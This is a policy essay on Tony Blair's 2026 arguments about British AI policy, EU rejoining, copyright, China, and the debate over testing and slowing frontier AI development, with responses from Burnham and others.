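Much cooperation doesn't require EU membership. When Blair, Marin and Renzi called on "Europe" to act, they included Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The staff who wrote their paper suggested coalitions of willing countries, formed through the European Political Community, a forum that includes governments outside the EU. According to LBC, a later TBI report on energy, introduced by Blair and Renzi, argued for a "common market framework" between Britain and the EU. *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026), from the think tank Chatham House,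 likewise advised Britain to seek sovereignty by coalition. Britain has something to offer partners now, before its economy recovers, because its AI Security Institute gives it a standing that, the paper said, "capital cannot buy".

In September 2026 the institute's staff went further and proposed that Britain work towards rejoining a "significantly reformed" EU over the next decade, and accept free movement and payments into the EU budget in return, according to The News International's *Tony Blair's think tank urges UK to work toward rejoining EU* (2026). Blair's foreword was more conditional. He wanted Britain to signal its intention to rejoin "if the terms are right" and to open negotiations with no subject excluded. He also wanted the EU to become a flexible "Europe of nation-states" that could act as a superpower beside America and China. A decade would give Britain time to grow stronger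 and the EU time to reform.

*Today in motivated reasoning news* (2026), a post on the Open University blog The European Union and the UK, agreed with Blair that Britain needs a positive vision of its relationship with Europe, but found much of the rest of his argument wishful. The EU is larger than Britain and has less need of a deal. The post argued that the EU has never let the preferences of non-members change it, and that it makes new members adjust when they join. In the early 1970s its members agreed a common fisheries policy just before countries with large fishing waters joined, so that the newcomers would have no say in it. The EU did much the same with farm and regional funding before it admitted Central and Eastern European states in the 2000s, when Blair was prime minister. The post also doubted that Europe could speak with one voice while letting each country do as it likes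 when it needs to.

Blair's technology condition is hard to meet if non-members cannot change EU policy. Britain could not make the AI rules lighter from outside, and Blair says it cannot fully join until they are lighter. The members would have to change the rules for their own reasons. Blair sees signs of this in a more pragmatic European Parliament and in support for Draghi's ideas from the German chancellor and the Commission. He may be right, but then the change would have little to do with Britain's strength. A stronger economy would still help Britain negotiate the terms of entry, because a country that is doing well can more easily refuse a bad offer.

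### Copyright and the American alliance

Blair does not say how closeness to America should affect British rules on AI. His staff did in the Tony Blair Institute's 2025 paper *Rebooting Copyright*, which sets out the institute's position and has a foreword by Fernando Garibay of the Garibay Institute, not Blair.

The government had proposed letting developers train AI on publicly available works unless rights holders opted out. The staff supported this and warned against anything much stricter. They wrote that Britain would find it hard to enforce strict copyright law "without straining the transatlantic relationship" unless America had similar rules.

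A developer can train a model in a country that allows the copying of copyrighted work and then offer it in Britain. To stop this, Britain would have to apply its copyright rules to imported models, many of them American. The Trump administration had indicated that it would not regulate AI strictly and regarded other countries' attempts to do so as anti-competitive. The staff also feared that the most advanced tools might become unavailable in Britain.

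This is plausible, but it assumes that American law stays looser. The staff acknowledged that American courts were deciding such cases one by one, and that the publisher Thomson Reuters had already won a ruling against a competitor that trained AI on its material. If American courts end up protecting rights holders, a strict British law would differ little from American law.

The staff also noted that the opt-out would bring Britain broadly into line with the EU. The copyright compromise they thought Washington could accept was therefore close to the European one, which doesn't fit well with Blair's picture of a Europe hostile to technology. Singapore and Japan are more permissive than the EU or the British proposal.

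The government has since moved away from the proposal. The law firm Proskauer describes the government's later report on copyright as creator-friendly, and says it steps back from plans that would have given developers a clearer legal framework for training. This doesn't yet test the staff's warning, because declining to loosen the law is different from enforcing a strict one against American companies.

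### Room to deal with China

In the essay, Blair repeats his formula of strength plus engagement towards China. In technology, how far Britain can engage depends largely on what America allows. The rule he applied to Huawei was that Britain sides with Washington where American security is at stake, and American governments now treat advanced chips and frontier models as security matters too. A British government following this rule could still work with Chinese scientists on AI safety or medicine, or use Chinese open-weight models for non-sensitive work, as long as Washington did not object. It could not plan far ahead, because American policy changes, as it did over the H200 chip.

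Blair's remarks in Tianjin suggest a way for Britain to gain more freedom to act. A Europe with its own compute and a stronger military could refuse an American demand more easily than Britain can alone. But that Europe doesn't exist yet, and on the institute's timetable Britain might not rejoin it until the mid-2030s. Until then, he is asking Britain to stay close to America and keep a useful relationship with China. In AI, Britain's ties to America will usually determine how much of a relationship it can have with China.

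### Labour's replies

Most of the replies from Labour were about domestic policy. Burnham wrote on X that the essay "requires a considered response" and promised one the next day, The Journal reported. Ahmed reports in *The Real Radicalism the Moment Requires* that Burnham criticised Blair for not mentioning inequality once in 5,700 words. Blair does not use the word, but he does write about social justice and says that growth is essential to it. A piece on LabourList (2026), a news site for party members, argued that the Labour government certainly did not benefit from the intervention.

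Blair wants cheap energy to take priority over clean energy, partly because AI needs so much energy. Torsten Bell, a Treasury minister, replied by defending the government's net-zero plans. Ahmed complained that Bell had presented the plans as a cost the country could bear, when he could have called them the cheapest energy strategy available. If they are the cheapest, Britain mostly does not have to choose between clean and cheap energy.

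Burnham later became prime minister. He is friendlier to rejoining the EU than this exchange might suggest, and said early on that he hoped it would happen in his lifetime. By September he was more guarded. In the week that Blair's foreword called for joining to be a "cornerstone" of the government's ten-year plan, Burnham told journalists that any plans to join were "for another day", according to Withers (2026), in *Blair gives Burnham some European pre-conference counsel*. According to Franklin (2026), in *Why won’t Burnham listen to Britain’s ex-PMs on Europe?*, six former prime ministers, including Blair, voiced concerns about his European agenda in November, and he called his predecessors "stuck in the past".

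Burnham has since signed an agreement with Brussels that lets food and farm products cross the border freely. Toynbee (2026) reports in *Britain Is on Its Way Back to Europe* that the government values the deal at £17 billion a year by 2040. Burnham and Blair still disagree over whether Britain should hold a referendum before rejoining. Blair sees no need for one, Withers reports, while Burnham calls rejoining without one "unthinkable". Polls show 56 per cent in favour of rejoining and 30 per cent against, but Toynbee warns that David Cameron trusted a similarly soft majority in 2016. British voters might reject rejoining even if Europe carried out all of Draghi's recommendations.

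## The risk of falling behind and the calls to slow AI down

Fear of AI itself was also growing in September 2026. That month Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic, accused AI developers of "gambling with our lives". The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, backed calls to "pace" work on frontier models. On 21 September Blair responded by warning governments not to give in to a "techlash", a public backlash against AI (Koopman, *Tony Blair warns leaders to resist growing AI 'techlash'*, 2026).

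Blair called AI "the defining technological reality of our age" and thought leaders should stop asking whether it is good or bad. He had written much the same in his May essay. Walsh (2026) objected to that essay in *Shoehorning AI into politics is the worst idea imaginable*, calling the pressure on politicians to spread AI through public life "a self-generated hallucination". In September Blair also warned that countries that failed to absorb major technologies in the past had suffered "profound and compounding disadvantage".

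### More testing and more use

Blair's staff published reports alongside his warning. They argued that governments should neither let AI companies do as they like nor sharply slow AI development. They wanted a much bigger system of independent testing, and an overhaul of government so that it uses AI far more. The Tony Blair Institute's *Insights* page listed a paper on each subject that month. The paper on government calls for a stronger centre that drives technological change across the whole state.

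Blair also wants AI at the heart of intelligence operations (Harding, 2026, *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair*). Britain has already started. Anne Keast-Butler, the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, said the agency was embedding frontier AI deeper into its work, to translate foreign languages and to find "needles in haystacks" (Newswav, *AI is ‘unstoppable force’ that the UK must harness for good*). Falling behind is a clear danger because a spy agency needs tools at least as good as its opponents'.

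The testing proposal relies on what the staff call AI assurance, which means measuring how trustworthy an AI system is and telling people the result. The Tony Blair Institute's July commentary, *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026), calls for accreditation bodies, certification schemes and trained professionals to do this work. Someone turned down for a job or a benefit by an AI system would then know that an outsider had tested it, and would have a way to seek redress.

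It is not clear how well this would work. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found limited evidence that current approaches to assurance are effective, and warned that many of them rely on companies' assessments of themselves (Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026)). Independent testers would address the reliance on self-assessment, but not the shortage of evidence. And a certificate for a hiring tool does nothing to stop developers from building systems they cannot control, which is the danger that worries many advocates of pacing.

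Britain's AI Security Institute works on that danger, but it cannot make a developer wait. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, it was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models.

### How the warning changed

In June 2023 Blair and William Hague, a former Conservative Party leader, published a report called *A New National Purpose*. They proposed a national laboratory to research and test safe AI, and wanted its findings to guide both a British and an international regulator. Times Higher Education's *Blair and Hague urge creation of new national AI laboratory* adds that they also wanted to reduce Britain's heavy reliance on the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. They thought the Alan Turing Institute, the existing national body, had failed to keep Britain at the forefront, and wanted the government to wind it down.

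Blair was already worried about speed. Later that month he told an audience at Chatham House that governments and businesses had to "get to grips" with a technology that would "change everything" (Ebrahimi, *Governments and businesses must get to grips with AI, Tony Blair warns*, 2023). In October, shortly before Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety, his staff wrote that countries which adapted quickly would thrive and the rest would "be left behind" (Tony Blair Institute, *As the UK's AI Safety Summit Approaches, Governments Must Take Steps*, 2023). In the version published by the Jamaica Observer, *Gov'ts must take steps to harness AI* (2023), they also denied any trade-off between safety and progress.

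By January 2025 Blair and Hague were emphasising what AI could do for Britain. In *The New AI Action Plan Offers the UK a Way* (2025), they welcomed the Starmer government's AI Action Plan as a way to "get back on track". They opened with examples of software that speeds up office work, spots cancer in hospital scans twice as fast and helps the police catch violent criminals.

Safety remained part of Blair's programme, but its purpose changed. The 2023 laboratory was meant to find out how to make powerful AI safe, while the 2026 assurance system is meant largely to make people confident enough to use AI, and the staff expect it to lower barriers to adoption. This is partly because Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023, which gave Blair and Hague much of what they had asked for. Governments were also moving the same way. Lawfare, an American publication on law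 and national security, describes a shift from the 2023 and 2024 summits, which focused on safety, to the 2025 Paris summit, which concentrated on economic opportunity.

In 2026, people inside the leading AI laboratories began to call for restraint. Blair responded by recommending more testing, but he did not revive his 2023 proposal for an international regulator. That is a pity, because the proposal fits the situation in 2026 better than it did when he made it.

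### Which countries fell behind?

Koopman quotes no historical example from Blair, who usually turns to the Industrial Revolution. That example partly supports him. Countries that industrialised late were poorer and weaker for generations, and several lost wars or territory to countries that had industrialised earlier. But if the disadvantage compounded without limit, a late starter could never catch up, and China, which missed the Industrial Revolution almost entirely, is now one of Blair's two superpowers. Its recovery suggests that falling behind can be reversed, though China suffered terribly in between, so this is no reason for complacency.

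In July, Blair's staff argued that public anxiety after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, along with reactive political decisions, held nuclear energy back for decades and denied many countries cheap, clean power. They fear that bans on new data centres will hold AI back in the same way.

The economic harm is hard to see when comparing whole countries. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 and is still richer per head than France, which gets most of its electricity from nuclear power. High costs also limited the industry's growth, and American utilities were cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island. The staff's argument about emissions is stronger.

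The nuclear example may even be an argument against moving fast. The backlash came after accidents, and Chernobyl turned voters against nuclear power even in countries that had nothing to do with it. The staff note that AI "has not had an equivalent moment". If one bad accident can set a technology back by decades everywhere, a government that wants its citizens to adopt AI has a strong interest in American and Chinese laboratories developing it carefully.

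Liz Kendall, a Labour MP, offers a more recent example in *Prepare or decline* (2026). She writes that Britain led the Industrial Revolution but missed the opportunities of the internet and fell behind. Yet the British adopted the internet quickly, and they shop online more than most Europeans do. Britain lacked companies on the scale of Google or Amazon. If that is why it fell behind, wide adoption was not enough, which weakens the argument that Britain should adopt AI and leave others to develop the most advanced systems.

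### Building AI and using it

A country can fall behind in AI by not building frontier models or by not using them. The advice from Blair and his staff is mostly about using them. Jakob Mökander, then the institute's director of science and technology policy, thought adoption was Britain's best hope (Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK's 'superpower' ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute*). The institute has since proposed a national open-source laboratory that would give Britain influence "without trying to own the frontier" (Tony Blair Institute's *Reimagined State*).

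The July commentary is less consistent. The staff wrote that "leadership at the frontier will be necessary" to protect national interests, but if the institute's other papers are right, almost no country can lead at the frontier. This claim makes any slowing of AI look like a threat to every country, even though most were never competing for that lead.

Amodei and Altman propose slowing the development of AI, while Blair warns mainly against slowing its adoption. These positions are compatible, because a government could require American laboratories to develop models more slowly while putting existing models into every hospital and tax office. The measures that the July commentary criticises are also different from slowing development. They include temporary limits on connecting data centres to the grid around Dublin and a proposed American moratorium on new AI data centres. These would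 restrict the compute that people need to use AI, whether or not anyone trains a better model.

In Britain, too, distrust seems to be a bigger obstacle to adoption than the quality of the models. In the institute's 2025 polling, nearly half of adults had not used a generative AI tool in the previous year, and 38 per cent named distrust of its outputs as the main barrier (Tony Blair Institute's *Almost twice as many Britons see AI as a risk*). The commentary also reported that 45 per cent of British adults saw AI as a risk to society and 16 per cent as an opportunity, while 76 per cent of Indians said they trusted it. Better models might win over some doubters, but so might evidence that someone is in control of the technology.

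The IPPR (2026), a left-leaning British think tank, has another explanation for the backlash, which is that ministers have concentrated on accelerating AI without showing how most people would benefit. It wants a sovereign AI fund to share the gains with the public. If it is right, neither certificates nor slower development of frontier AI will do much to persuade people who expect the profits to go to others.

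### Would a slower frontier hurt Britain?

Amodei's plan is fairly modest, and he opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Without a wait, AI that speeds up its own development could leave people too little time to find out whether a model is safe before it helps to make its successor. Britain's AI Security Institute shares part of this concern. In a letter that Burnham read to MPs on 30 November, it said companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was accelerating development (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

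A delay of three months per generation would do very little harm to an adopting country. A government that needs years to reorganise its health service will hardly notice. If America and China both slowed down, the gap between them and the middle powers might shrink. Blair ought to count that as a gain, since his argument is about rank.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wants developers to move "as fast as we can" without compromising safety. He dismissed predictions that AI will cause human extinction by the end of the decade as "not grounded in science". There is a good case for speed, because sick people lose out when a useful model arrives late, and those defending computer networks may need the best model available. But rejecting one extreme prediction doesn't show that the lesser dangers are small. Huang also has a commercial interest in a race, because Nvidia sells the chips that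 developers use. Amodei has one too, since rules that suit the leading companies may keep out their competitors, and Krasodomski warned against using Anthropic's alarm as an excuse to entrench American laboratories.

Pacing could still hurt Britain. If companies kept building at full speed but delayed releasing their models abroad, American firms and agencies would have the best AI while British ones waited, much as they did in June. A slowdown that only America observed would be worse from Blair's point of view, because he has said the West must keep its technological superiority over China. Leavy (2026) makes this serious objection in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, but it doesn't apply to a slowdown that China joins.

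### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The staff wrote in July that frontier development "will continue regardless of national policy choices". This is true of Britain's choices but not of America's and China's, because those two countries together host most of the world's AI compute.

An agreement to slow AI down would be hard to reach. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. In *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert told the broadcaster CNA that slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties. Still, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Donald Trump and Xi Jinping before they met in September, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

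After that meeting the United States announced a dialogue on AI between the two governments and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks mentioned that agreement.

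None of this limits how fast anyone may train a model, and Blair does not appear to have commented publicly on a deal to do so. Such a deal could fit his formula of strength plus engagement, since a joint limit would leave America's lead roughly where it is. But he wrote in 2018 that he did not expect a worldwide agreement on technology, and he may still not expect one.

### Burnham as broker

Burnham is more hopeful. At about the time of Blair's warning, he told reporters in New York that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a global agreement on AI. He said Britain could be an "honest broker" because of its relationships with the EU, the United States and China, and the expertise of its AI Security Institute (Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Warnings from people who know the technology had made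 him think again, though he did not want to be a "doom-monger". He also said governments, not technology companies, must make the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*).

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 is a sensible place to seek agreement on AI because it includes America, China and India as well as the larger middle powers. But it works by consensus, and Trump has called warnings that AI threatens humanity's existence a "HOAX". Beijing may also doubt that a country so dependent on American security and AI can be an honest broker. In October, Burnham's own government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover (Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

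By the end of November Burnham sounded more alarmed, telling MPs that the world faced a "tipping point" and that frontier models were advancing much faster than anyone had expected (Asharq Al-Awsat's *World at AI ‘Tipping Point’, UK PM Warns* (2026)). The week before, attackers using AI tools had targeted the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays Britain's benefits (Digital Journal's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026)). Blair could fairly cite the attack as proof that governments cannot "protect themselves from AI by ignoring it". Burnham can cite it too, because a country that doesn't build frontier models and is slow to use them still has to defend itself against people who use them.
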